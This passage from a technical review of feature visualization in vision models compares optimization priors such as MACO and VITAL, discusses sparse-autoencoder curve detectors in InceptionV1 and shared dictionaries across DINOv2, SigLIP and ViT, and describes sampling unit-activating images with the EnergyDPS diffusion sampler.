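The kind of information a prior adds affects how hard it is to tell its contribution from the encoder's. MACO's prior is a single grid of magnitudes used for every unit. It can give all the images a similar look and rule out some, such as pure stripes, but it can't add a dog to one unit's image and a car to another's. Any difference between two MACO images made with the same settings therefore comes from the targets or from chance. Other priors add more information. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) makes clearer images from a CLIP model using batch normalization from convolutional networks, so some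 of what looks like CLIP's knowledge of natural images comes from other networks. A trained image generator, such as the diffusion models some researchers now use, has learned to produce whole objects and can turn a hint of fur into a complete animal.

VITAL's prior is different in kind because its reference images are chosen separately for each unit, so they can determine what the optimizer draws. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding images of other classes to the reference set for class outputs of a ResNet50. With 20 such images, CLIP recognized the intended class in 47% of the results, down from 67%, while the ResNet50 still assigned over 99% of them to the intended class. The added images changed the pictures considerably without changing the network's classification, so a high activation doesn't show that the content of a VITAL image came from the network. In a preliminary analysis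 with reference images chosen at random, without regard to class or activation, the results lost all coherence.

This limits what a VITAL image can add for someone who already has the photographs. If the top-activating images suggest the label "curve", a VITAL image made from them will probably show a curve too, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In the earlier example of a feature that responds to curves in every photograph but even more to striped curves, VITAL would show plain curves, while MACO could reveal the preference for stripes. MACO is better for finding out how a feature behaves beyond the dataset, although its images are less attractive. VITAL is better for showing a person what the feature usually responds to.

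The same problem affects a comparison of neurons with dictionary features. MACO can keep the prior constant while only the direction changes, but in VITAL the reference images change with the direction, so dictionary features might give cleaner pictures only because their top-activating photographs are more alike. VITAL can also hide the polysemanticity one wants to measure. To handle neurons that respond to several things, Görgün and colleagues sort the reference crops into clusters and make a separate image from each. For one channel of ResNet50, this gives a clear image of a burrito and another of a dog's body, although the channel is as polysemantic as before.

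## InceptionV1: new curve detectors and a split neuron

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) was an early test of SAE features with optimized images. Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which have 1,056 neurons in total. Other researchers had already sorted these neurons by hand into families, such as line, curve and fur detectors, and had listed the ones that fit no family. Gorton could therefore check whether SAE features reproduce the known detectors and whether they help explain the unclassified neurons.

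### The setup

The dictionaries were small by later standards. The SAE for the first layer, conv2d0, has twice as many features as inputs, those for conv2d1 and conv2d2 have four times as many, and those for mixed3a and mixed3b have eight times as many. Training used an L1 penalty and ran through 5 billion activation vectors. The vectors came from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, so training reused each one hundreds of times. Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations to avoid wasting computation.

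The layers mixed3a and mixed3b each run convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches and join the outputs. Again to save computation, Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where earlier work had found most of mixed3b's curve detectors.

The optimized images came from Lucent, a PyTorch library for the Fourier-based method. Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in its normalization layers, which changed the network's behavior significantly. Gorton corrected this so that the neurons would be the ones earlier researchers had described.

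For comparison with real images, Gorton divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each. A feature whose top-activating photographs all show curves could still respond to something else at half its highest activation, which neither those photographs nor an optimized image would reveal.

### Features that match no neuron

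Gorton shows one feature from each layer next to the neuron most involved in representing it. A feature's decoder direction has one entry for each neuron, and the most involved neuron is the one with the largest entry. The SAE splits a neuron into the features whose decoder directions have the largest entries for that neuron.

Feature 196 in conv2d1 responds fairly consistently, at all activation levels, to brightness gradients, where an image passes gradually from light to dark. The neuron most involved is number 44, which earlier researchers could not assign to any family. The SAE splits this neuron into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, for color contrast, and for edges regardless of which side is darker, as one would expect if the neuron helps represent several features at once.

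A second example is less clear. Feature 95 in mixed3b responds to boundaries between objects in general. The neuron most involved, number 376, also responds to boundaries, but more strongly if there is fur on one side. The SAE appears to split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector with the same orientation. However, the neuron could also be a single boundary detector that responds somewhat more to fur, since an SAE with more features than it needs could split that in two as well.

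### Testing curve features with drawings

Ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves, each at its own orientation, as their optimized images clearly show. But an optimized image shows only the orientation at which a neuron responds most. It doesn't show how quickly the response falls off as the curve rotates, or whether no neuron covers some orientations.

Photographs help little here because they aren't labeled with the orientation and radius of the curves in them. Researchers studying the curve neurons therefore drew their own curves, varied both properties in small steps and recorded the activation for each drawing. Each neuron responded to one continuous range of orientations and to a wide range of radii. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used a similar test to show that hand-built curve neurons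 respond much like the trained ones.

A radial tuning plot summarizes the results. Direction from the center represents the curve's orientation and distance represents the activation, so each neuron appears as a petal. The petals of the ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones.

Gorton ran this test on the SAE features of the 5×5 branch. Some features closely match the known curve neurons, while others respond most to orientations that fall between those the neurons cover. The latter are the "missing" curve detectors in the paper's title. This result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an optimized image, so it can be used to check one. If the image shows a curve at a certain orientation, the feature should respond most to drawings at that orientation.

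The drawings are limited too, because they test only what someone thought to draw. For example, optimized images of curve neurons also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which a test with plain curves would not have revealed. Researchers call this combing and have several possible explanations for it. Tests with the drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so a single drawing is weak evidence.

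### A neuron that mixes two curves

Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. Such double-curve neurons partly cover the gaps in the tuning plot, which suggests that the missing detectors might be in neurons that each store two curve features.

The three SAE features with the largest weights on neuron 359 only partly fit this idea. Two are single-curve detectors, one for each orientation, but the third responds to both curves, like the neuron. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

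An example shows why the penalty could have this effect. Suppose a left curve activates neuron 359 and neuron A by 1 each, and a right curve activates neuron 359 and neuron B by 1 each. The penalty in these SAEs adds up the lengths of the vectors that the features contribute to the reconstruction.

| Features used to rebuild a left curve | Lengths added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| one left-curve feature | √2 | 1.41 |
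| a double-curve feature for neuron 359 and another feature for neuron A | 1 + 1 | 2 |

Both options rebuild the vector exactly, but the first has a smaller penalty, and the difference matters more in training as $\lambda$ grows.

The L1 penalty's known tendency to lower all activations can't explain the result, because it would have lowered all three features. But a stronger penalty could also suppress a double-curve feature that the network really uses, if two single-curve features can replace it. The experiment covers only one neuron and three SAEs, and it makes superposition the more likely explanation for this neuron but doesn't prove it.

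### What the examples leave open

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples, which seem representative but don't make a systematic case. The choice of examples probably favors the SAE, because a feature picked for being easy to interpret will usually look clearer than its nearest neuron. Starting from the clearest neurons would favor the neurons instead. There was also no blind rating, in which people judge images without knowing whether they come from neurons or features. Later researchers have compared neurons and features quantitatively.

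Another limitation is that the SAEs were trained on single branches. After the paper first appeared, Gorton trained SAEs on all branches of mixed3b together and found that many features are spread across branches. Even the features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there, and some features had almost none. An SAE trained on one branch therefore misses some features and captures only part of others, and an optimized image made from it shows only what that part responds to. The curve detectors are probably the least affected, since they are among the features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch.

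Optimized images are also easiest to interpret in the early layers, because curves and edges are simple shapes. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using TopK SAEs trained on all branches. Many features in these layers respond to animals, for example to animals facing left or right, or to a dog's fur. Bozoukov also used Lucent and found the optimized images for these layers very abstract and hard to interpret without the photographs, though the two usually agreed.

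### Rotated copies of the same feature

Curve detectors at different orientations are rotated copies of one another, but an ordinary SAE cannot represent this relationship. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary that can. It takes the activation vector for an image and predicts the vectors for 32 versions of that image: 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each feature's decoder therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating a feature amounts to shifting its blocks, so one can compare two features in every rotation and keep the best match.

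Compared this way, the features of mixed3b form clear clusters that largely match the families researchers had found by hand. The features of an ordinary SAE form less distinct clusters, perhaps partly because Gorton compared them without trying rotations. The blocks also show how symmetrical a feature is. A line feature matches itself after a rotation of 180 degrees, while a curve feature needs a full turn.

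### Many detectors or one continuous feature

There is another way to read the missing curve detectors. Suppose the layer represents a curve's orientation $\theta$ by the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. A feature whose encoder row is twice the unit vector at angle $\varphi$, with a bias of −1, then has the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\cos(\theta - \varphi) - 1\big)$$

This is highest at $\theta = \varphi$ and zero for curves more than 60 degrees away, so it would appear as a petal in the tuning plot. Such a feature exists for every $\varphi$, and an SAE could find six curve detectors or sixty. Optimizing an image for any of them would produce a clear curve, but the number of detectors would depend on the SAE as well as on the network.

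Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested this on artificial data in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A manifold here is a continuous set of points, such as a circle, that represents one varying property. With points on a circle, SAEs could keep lowering their loss by using dozens of features, each covering a smaller arc. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, adding features stopped helping at about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

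They also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the features had decoder directions almost identical to another feature's. The SAE may have divided a manifold very finely, or it may just have learned some features twice, since the L1 penalty is the same for one feature as for two copies that share its activation. In language models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs cover manifolds with many local features, each of which captures only a small part of the concept.

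Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, returned to the curve detectors with a block-sparse featurizer, a method designed for manifolds. It resembles an SAE but groups its directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. An active block can use all its directions freely. The length of the block's part of the code indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variant it is.

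Fel and colleagues first repeated the tuning test and again found that SAE features, this time from a TopK SAE, fill most of the gaps between the neurons. This is the closest thing to a replication of the original result. A single block of 16 directions, by contrast, was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve makes one full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's output follows a wave that repeats once, 18% a wave that repeats twice and 12% one that repeats three times. To check that the faster waves were not noise, they kept only the slowest wave in the input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. Each faster wave then accounted for only 0.04% of the variation.

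Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the SAE features are fragments of one continuous curve manifold, but the noise test doesn't rule out separate detectors. A ring of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would also produce the faster waves, because a narrow peak contains high frequencies. The experiment does show that one block can describe the whole family, which makes it doubtful that each gap-filling feature is a separate thing the network has learned.

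Maximizing one direction yields only one variant of such a feature, so Fel and colleagues choose several points along a path through a block and use MACO to optimize an image for each. They did this for blocks trained on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. In one block, the images change gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

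## DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer: one shared feature, three images

The SAE features of InceptionV1 describe a single network. To check whether another network has the same feature, one can train an SAE on each and look for a match, as Stevens and colleagues did by eye for the Brazilian feature in CLIP and DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid this matching by training one dictionary on three vision encoders together, so that each feature has the same number in all three. They then optimize an image of the feature for each encoder.

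### One code for three models

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP on images paired with text, as CLIP was. The supervised vision transformer (ViT) was trained to predict ImageNet class labels. The shared dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the length of the three models' longest activation vector, which has 768 numbers.

Each model $i$ has its own SAE encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same code. For each patch, the SAE encoder turns the model's final-layer vector $h^{(i)}$ into a TopK code $z$, and the decoder $D^{(j)}$ of any model $j$ turns this code into an estimate of that model's vector for the same patch. Each training step picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations and adds up the errors of all three reconstructions:

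$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert h^{(j)} - D^{(j)} z \big\rVert$$

The step then updates only the SAE encoder and decoder of model $i$. DINOv2's decoder therefore learns only from DINOv2's codes, and it is the SAE encoders that are trained to agree. Suppose DINOv2's decoder uses entry 7 of the code for curves. When a step picks SigLIP, SigLIP's SAE encoder can lower the error on DINOv2's activations by also putting curves in entry 7. It doesn't have to, and the loss also falls if it does so for only some curves.

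The method needs vectors for the same part of the image from all three models. SigLIP has no class token, so Thasarathan and colleagues drop the class tokens of the other two. DINOv2 cuts images into patches 14 pixels wide, while the others use 16, so the researchers interpolate DINOv2's token grid to match. They also standardize each model's activations, because their typical size differs between models.

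A shared feature is one index with an encoder row and a decoder direction for each of the three models. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that such training aligns only the indices, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. Whether the three versions mean the same thing has to be measured.

### Three images for one index

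Thasarathan and colleagues call their visualization method coordinated activation maximization. For feature $k$ and model $i$, it looks for the image

$$x^{(i)}_{\star} = \arg\max_{x}\; z^{(i)}_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $z^{(i)}_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ when model $i$ processes the image. The index is the only thing the three searches have in common. Each image has its own optimization, and no term in the objective compares one image with another. In place of the penalty, they use MACO, the phase-optimization method of Fel and colleagues.

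In the examples shown, the method produces recognizable images for all three models. The features include curves, crosses, round objects, keypads, objects seen from above, animal haunches and faces in a crowd.

The main difference they report is that, for simple and mid-level patterns such as curves, DINOv2's images contain larger shapes than the other two models' images. They also report that DINOv2's version of the curve feature responds more strongly than the others, particularly to large curves.

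The settings could also produce a difference in scale, but not all of them would do so in this direction. If a feature responds best to a shape $p$ patches wide and the model receives $n$ patches per side, the shape fills $p/n$ of the width. An image 224 pixels wide gives SigLIP 14 patches per side and DINOv2 16, so a shape four patches wide fills 29% of the width for SigLIP and 25% for DINOv2. Patch size alone would therefore make DINOv2's shapes slightly smaller, and a larger input would shrink them further. Wider crops would enlarge them, because the model receives only a crop at each step, and a shape that fills a quarter of the crop takes up more of the finished image when the crop is wider. Interpolating the tokens might also favor larger shapes, because it blends neighboring patches and so favors patterns that activate several neighbors at once.

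One could settle this without an optimizer by drawing curves of many sizes and recording which size activates the feature most in each model. Researchers made similar drawings for the curve neurons of InceptionV1.

Some features are active almost only in SigLIP, and their images contain printed text. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", or to some of its letters on a sign or bottle cap. Another responds to musical instruments and to written notes. The optimized images for these features show both the object and the print. This fits SigLIP's training on images and text, although the dictionary was not trained on activations from SigLIP's text encoder. The photographs already showed both kinds of content, so the optimized images confirm the features' labels without changing them.

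### Birds in the brown grass

A heatmap colors each patch of a photograph by a feature's value there. For another shared feature, the colored patches lie on brown grass, so "brown grass" is the natural label. In some of the models, however, the optimized image for this feature also contains birds. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that animals also influence the feature's activation.

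A heatmap doesn't show such an influence well, because it marks where a feature is active and not what made it active. Through attention, the vector for a patch of grass can depend on a bird elsewhere in the picture, much as the CLIP feature at an open mouth also depends on eyes and a nose. If that happens here, the label gives the right location but only part of the cause. The birds can't come from MACO's prior, which is the same for every feature.

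This doesn't prove that "brown grass with birds" is the better label. The encoder row may overlap with the direction for birds, so that a bird raises the feature's value even though birds have little to do with the feature in ordinary photographs. ImageNet also has dozens of bird classes, so a model may have learned that a blurred brown texture around a bird is usually grass. The bird would then help the model recognize unclear grass but make no difference in a sharp photograph of a meadow.

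Editing photographs would distinguish these explanations. One could take pictures of brown grass without animals, paste a bird into one copy of each and a stone of similar size and color into another, and compare the results.

| What the bird changes, compared with the stone | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The feature's value rises on the grass patches | Birds are part of the context that the feature depends on |
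| The value rises only on the bird's own patches | The feature also responds directly to birds, or its encoder row leaks |
| The value rises only when the grass is blurred | The bird helps the model recognize the grass |
| Nothing | The birds matter only in optimized images, or appeared by chance |

Thasarathan and colleagues did not run such a test. The optimized image raises doubt about the label in a way the heatmaps did not. Only some of the images contain birds, so the label might be correct for one model and incomplete for another, even though the feature has the same index in both.

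New photographs can also correct a label, without any optimization. Another shared feature responds to the lower jaws of animals in ImageNet. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, it responds to human jaws, so the label "animal jaw" was too narrow.

### How far the models share a feature

Comparing the three images makes sense only if the index means roughly the same thing in each model. The broadest evidence for this comes from cross-model reconstruction, in which one model's activations supply the code and another model's decoder uses it. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Thasarathan and colleagues report these values:

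| Model that supplies the code | SigLIP rebuilt | DINOv2 rebuilt | ViT rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The average score is 0.33 across models and 0.66 within a model. Zhu and Luo tested the method on the same three kinds of model and got 0.20 across models and 0.61 within them. The positive scores show that the code carries shared information, but they are hard to judge without knowing how much one could predict without a dictionary. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a shared dictionary on language models, compares its dictionary with a direct affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from one model's activations to another's. The dictionary does better than the best such map for all twelve pairs of models. The table above has no equivalent baseline. It also scores the whole code at once, so a few hundred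 well-aligned features could account for most of the result.

Two other measures look at single features. Firing entropy describes how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the models. If $p_i$ is the share of feature $k$'s activations that occur in model $i$, then

$$\mathrm{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

This measure is 1 if the feature is equally often active in all three models, $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$ if it is equally often active in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. The observed values cluster around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 features, about a sixth of the dictionary, have values near 1, and few are below 0.2. Those few include features active only in DINOv2, such as those for converging perspective lines and the tops of boxes.

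However, high entropy is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because it depends on how often a feature is active in each model, not on what activates it. A feature that responded to 1,000 patches of grass in SigLIP, 1,000 patches of sky in DINOv2 and 1,000 car wheels in ViT would get the maximum score of 1.

Co-firing, the stricter measure, is the share of a feature's activations in one model that occur on patches where the feature is also active in the other two. For the 1,000 features that contribute most to the reconstruction, the average is 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2. About 100 of these features reach 50% to 80%. These shares are far above chance for features that are rarely active. If a feature were active on 1% of patches in each model, independently, the expected share would be 0.01%. Still, when a typical feature among the 1,000 is active in one model, it is inactive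 in at least one of the others about two thirds of the time or more. Visualizations of the 100 or so features with the highest co-firing are therefore safer to compare across models than those of features chosen at random.

Thasarathan and colleagues also find that more widely shared features tend to contribute more to the reconstruction. The number of co-firings correlates with this contribution at 0.63, and at 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-firings. Part of this correlation probably comes from how they measure contribution. They calculate it from a feature's average activation, which rises with how often the feature is active, as does the number of co-firings.

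### Features that separate training does not find

If the shared features are real parts of each model, an ordinary SAE trained on that model alone should find many of them too. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues paired the decoder directions of the shared dictionary one to one with those of separately trained SAEs, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a pair as a match if its similarity was above 0.5.

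| Model | Shared features with a match | Average similarity, 1,000 most co-firing features |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.52 |

Random vectors with the same mean and variance gave no matches. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training preserves some of the ordinary features and may find others that separate training misses.

The second half of this conclusion needs another baseline, because two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of only about 0.5 between paired features from two TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different random seeds. The comparable figure for the shared dictionary is 0.36. This figure is the area under a curve of the share of features matched against a similarity threshold from 0 to 1, which equals the average similarity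 when no similarity is negative. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries and training differ between the two papers. Even so, it suggests that much of the mismatch would appear without joint training, and that an unmatched shared feature may be one that another run of an ordinary SAE would have found.

Whether two features count as a match also depends on the similarity threshold. Fel and colleagues use a pair with a similarity of 0.58 as an example of a feature with no counterpart in another run, but that pair would count as a match in the table above.

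Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement when all the vectors share an offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped DINOv2 activations into clusters and found an average similarity of 0.30 between the cluster centers, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the mean activation. They also report that the public code for *Archetypal SAE* omits the standardization described in the paper, so the figure of 0.5 may be too high. The shared dictionary is less susceptible to this problem because its training standardizes the activations and the random vectors produced no matches.

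A more direct test is to check whether the same feature index responds to the same kind of photograph in each model. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) takes the 50 images that activate a feature most in one model, counts their labels, and compares the counts with those from another model. The score is the sum of the smaller counts for each label divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one model's images have 40 grass labels and 10 bird labels, and the other's have 20 and 30, the score is (20 + 10) / (40 + 30) = 0.43. Universal SAEs averaged 0.22, and only 45% of their features were ever active in all three models. The paper's own method averaged 0.80.

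The low score is evidence against assuming that an index has one meaning, but the dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT might score higher. The test used different models (CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO), and matching text with images is harder than matching images with images. The tested dictionary also reconstructed DINO's own activations badly, with an $R^2$ of 0.11, compared with 0.77 for DINOv2 in the original paper.

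SPARC's high score comes largely from its selection rule. The rule adds up each feature's values over all models and keeps the features with the largest sums, so the same features are active for every model. With this rule and no training on cross-model reconstruction, the score was already 0.73. The rule also makes it awkward to visualize a feature separately for each model, because the code for one model depends on what the other models compute from the same image. Optimizing an image for DINO alone would mean changing the rule.

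### Separating the model from the optimizer

The published images are selected examples. Thasarathan and colleagues did not ask people to rate them, and they did not optimize images for neurons with the same settings. The images therefore show that MACO can produce recognizable pictures of shared features, but not how often it does or whether the pictures are cleaner than those of neurons. The researchers also mention that they could not identify a meaning for a small percentage of features.

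Differences between the models' images may come from the model, the settings or the random starting point, and one image per model is not enough to separate these causes. A control would have to account for all three.

The settings are the easiest to fix. All three searches should use the same image size, crops and number of steps, and give the models the same number of patches. DINOv2 gets 14 patches per side from an input 196 pixels wide, as SigLIP and ViT do from 224 pixels, so no interpolation is needed. One would first have to check on photographs that the dictionary still works for DINOv2 at that size. Repeating the search at a few other sizes would show whether the large curves depend on input size.

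One could measure the effect of chance by optimizing ten images per model from different random phases. If birds appeared in eight of ten images for ViT and in none for DINOv2, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but with counts of three and two, a difference between two single images would not be evidence that the models differ.

The remaining step is to show every image to all three models and measure the shared feature's activation in each, as a fraction of its value on that model's top-activating photographs. Suppose ViT's images contain birds and DINOv2's don't. If DINOv2's images activate the feature in ViT as strongly as ViT's own images do, birds are only one of several ways to activate it. If they activate it much less, ViT may depend on the birds, but an image also usually works best on the model it was optimized for, because optimization exploits fine patterns specific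 to that model. Repeating the test on two copies of ViT trained from different random seeds, with a shared dictionary of their own, would measure this advantage when the models differ only by chance. A gap between ViT and DINOv2 would suggest that they have learned different things only if it were clearly larger than the gap between the two copies.

To judge whether the images belong together, viewers could then see an image from one model and choose its partner from several images made for another model, only one of which has the same feature index. Neuron 7 in SigLIP has no connection with neuron 7 in DINOv2, so a neuron baseline would first require pairing neurons whose activations on photographs correlate across the models. Viewers would then do the same task with images made for these neurons by the same optimizer.

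## Sampling several images per unit: neurons and dictionary features compared

An optimized image shows one way to activate a unit, and repeating the search can produce similar content each time. For a neuron that responds to cats slightly more than to cars, every search might produce a cat. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore draw several images per unit from a probability distribution. In a pilot, they did this for 100 neurons and 100 dictionary features of a DINOv3 encoder, using the same sampler for both. This comes close to a fair comparison, in which only the direction differs.

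### A distribution instead of a maximum

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a unit. Zhou and colleagues look for another distribution $q$, whose images activate the unit but otherwise stay as close to natural images as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big)$$

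where the sum runs over all possible images. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as $q$ favors images that are rare under $p$.

A hard constraint would require every image from $q$ to activate the unit above some threshold. Zhou and colleagues use a soft constraint, under which only the average activation has to reach a target $m$:

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

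If natural images already reach $m$ on average, the solution is $p$ itself. Otherwise it is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

This multiplies each image's natural probability by an exponential of its activation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other distribution does better, take any candidate $q$ and work out its divergence from $q_\beta$:

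$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\beta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so every $q$ that meets the constraint satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta) \ge \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$$

The distribution $q_\beta$ reaches this lower bound exactly when its average activation is $m$. That average rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the activation, so each reachable target has one matching $\beta$.

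Activation maximization is an extreme case of the same idea. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) already described it as a search for the local peaks of a distribution defined by a neuron's response. Zhou and colleagues add that a peak can be very different from a typical sample. For example, a standard normal distribution is densest at its center, but in 196,608 dimensions (the number of values in a 256-by-256-pixel color image), nearly all samples lie about 443 units from the center.

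### What four samples can reveal

Suppose that 1% of natural images show a cat, 1% show a car and the rest show neither. A neuron's activation is 5 for a cat, 4 for a car and 0 otherwise. The formula for $q_\beta$ then gives these proportions:

| $\beta$ | Neither | Cats | Cars | Average activation | Chance that four samples include both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.1% |
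| 1 | 33% | 49% | 18% | 3.19 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 88% | 12% | 4.86 | 40% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 95% | 5% | 4.95 | 18% |

The most strongly activating image is always a cat. A set of four samples includes a car about half the time at $\beta = 1$, but less often as the strength increases.

In this example, a hard threshold is better than the soft constraint at revealing the neuron's weaker meaning, cars. A threshold of 3.5 keeps all the cats and cars, in equal numbers, with an average activation of 4.5. Four samples then include both with a probability of 88%. At the same average activation, the soft constraint gives 75% cats and 18% cars, which lowers the probability to 55%. Its samples are closer to natural images, however, with a KL divergence of 3.6 instead of 3.9.

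Zhou and colleagues prefer the soft constraint for other reasons. Strong activations are rare, so images that pass a threshold tend to lie just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, at equal average activation, the soft solution is at least as close to natural images as the hard one. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the soft constraint selects the closest of a set of candidates that includes the hard solution. They call closeness to natural images "interpretability", but the proof does not show that people understand the resulting images better.

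One of their features shows why it is useful to sample images below the maximum activation. At low activations, its samples show green surfaces with painted lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, they consistently contain a tennis ball, while the surroundings vary more. An image made only at the highest activation would suggest the label "tennis ball" and leave out the feature's response to court-like surfaces.

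### EnergyDPS

Sampling from $q_\beta$ requires the distribution of natural images, which has no known formula. Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time.

Earlier work also used learned generators as image priors. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used one to produce more realistic optimized images than earlier methods, though it worked better for some network designs than for others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the hand-designed penalties of that time match only the local statistics of natural images. Neuroscience researchers have also steered diffusion models. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) uses the gradient of a model that predicts the activity of a brain region, and *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting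 Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) uses models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex.

The new sampler, EnergyDPS, adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for image restoration. DPS steers a diffusion model toward images that agree with a measurement, such as a blurred photograph. EnergyDPS steers it toward images that activate a unit. It starts from pure noise $x_N$ and repeats four steps, counting $i$ down from $N$ to 1:

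1. The diffusion model receives the noisy image $x_i$ and outputs $\hat u_i$, the direction in which images become more probable at that noise level.
2. The sampler uses this direction to predict the finished image, $\hat x_0 = \big(x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,\hat u_i\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. The number $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 0 when the image is nearly all noise and close to 1 when there is little noise left.
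3. An ordinary generation step combines $x_i$ with $\hat x_0$ and adds a little fresh noise, which gives $x'_{i-1}$.
4. The encoder and the SAE process the predicted image $\hat x_0$, and the sampler adds the gradient of the feature's activation:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\, \beta\, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$$

The activation is computed from the predicted image because the encoder was trained on clean images. The gradient of the activation is then backpropagated through the SAE, the encoder and the diffusion model.

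The strength of the guidance depends on $\beta$ and the step sizes $\zeta_i$. When the activation exceeds a preset level, the sampler leaves out the gradient for that step. This prevents extreme activations, but the samples no longer follow $q_\beta$ exactly, because that distribution has no such limit.

A more basic approximation is in step 4. Exact sampling would require the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_i\big]$$

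which averages over all the clean images $x_0$ that the noisy image could still become. EnergyDPS measures the activation of a single image, the average of those possibilities. Early in the process, when the noise could still turn into a cat or a car, this average is a blur of both, and its activation may be unlike that of either. The paper's proof that the sampler is faithful covers the exact version. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EnergyDPS gives up exactness so that it can work for any feature without further training.

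This kind of guidance can also raise the activation without producing the right picture. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) steered a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The classifier's loss fell to a low level even in a run where the guidance failed. They attribute this to the kind of fine patterns behind adversarial examples. Averaging the gradient over random transformations of the predicted image reduced the problem. The published EnergyDPS algorithm doesn't include this step, so a high activation doesn't guarantee that the visible content caused it.

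### The encoder and the earlier methods

Zhou and colleagues call their encoder DINOv3 ResNeXt Large. They probably mean ConvNeXt Large, since DINOv3's convolutional models are ConvNeXts and the layer size fits. The encoder is a convolutional network, so it has positions but no patch or class tokens. They used layer 20 of stage 2, which has 768 numbers at each of 16 × 16 positions for an image 256 pixels wide.

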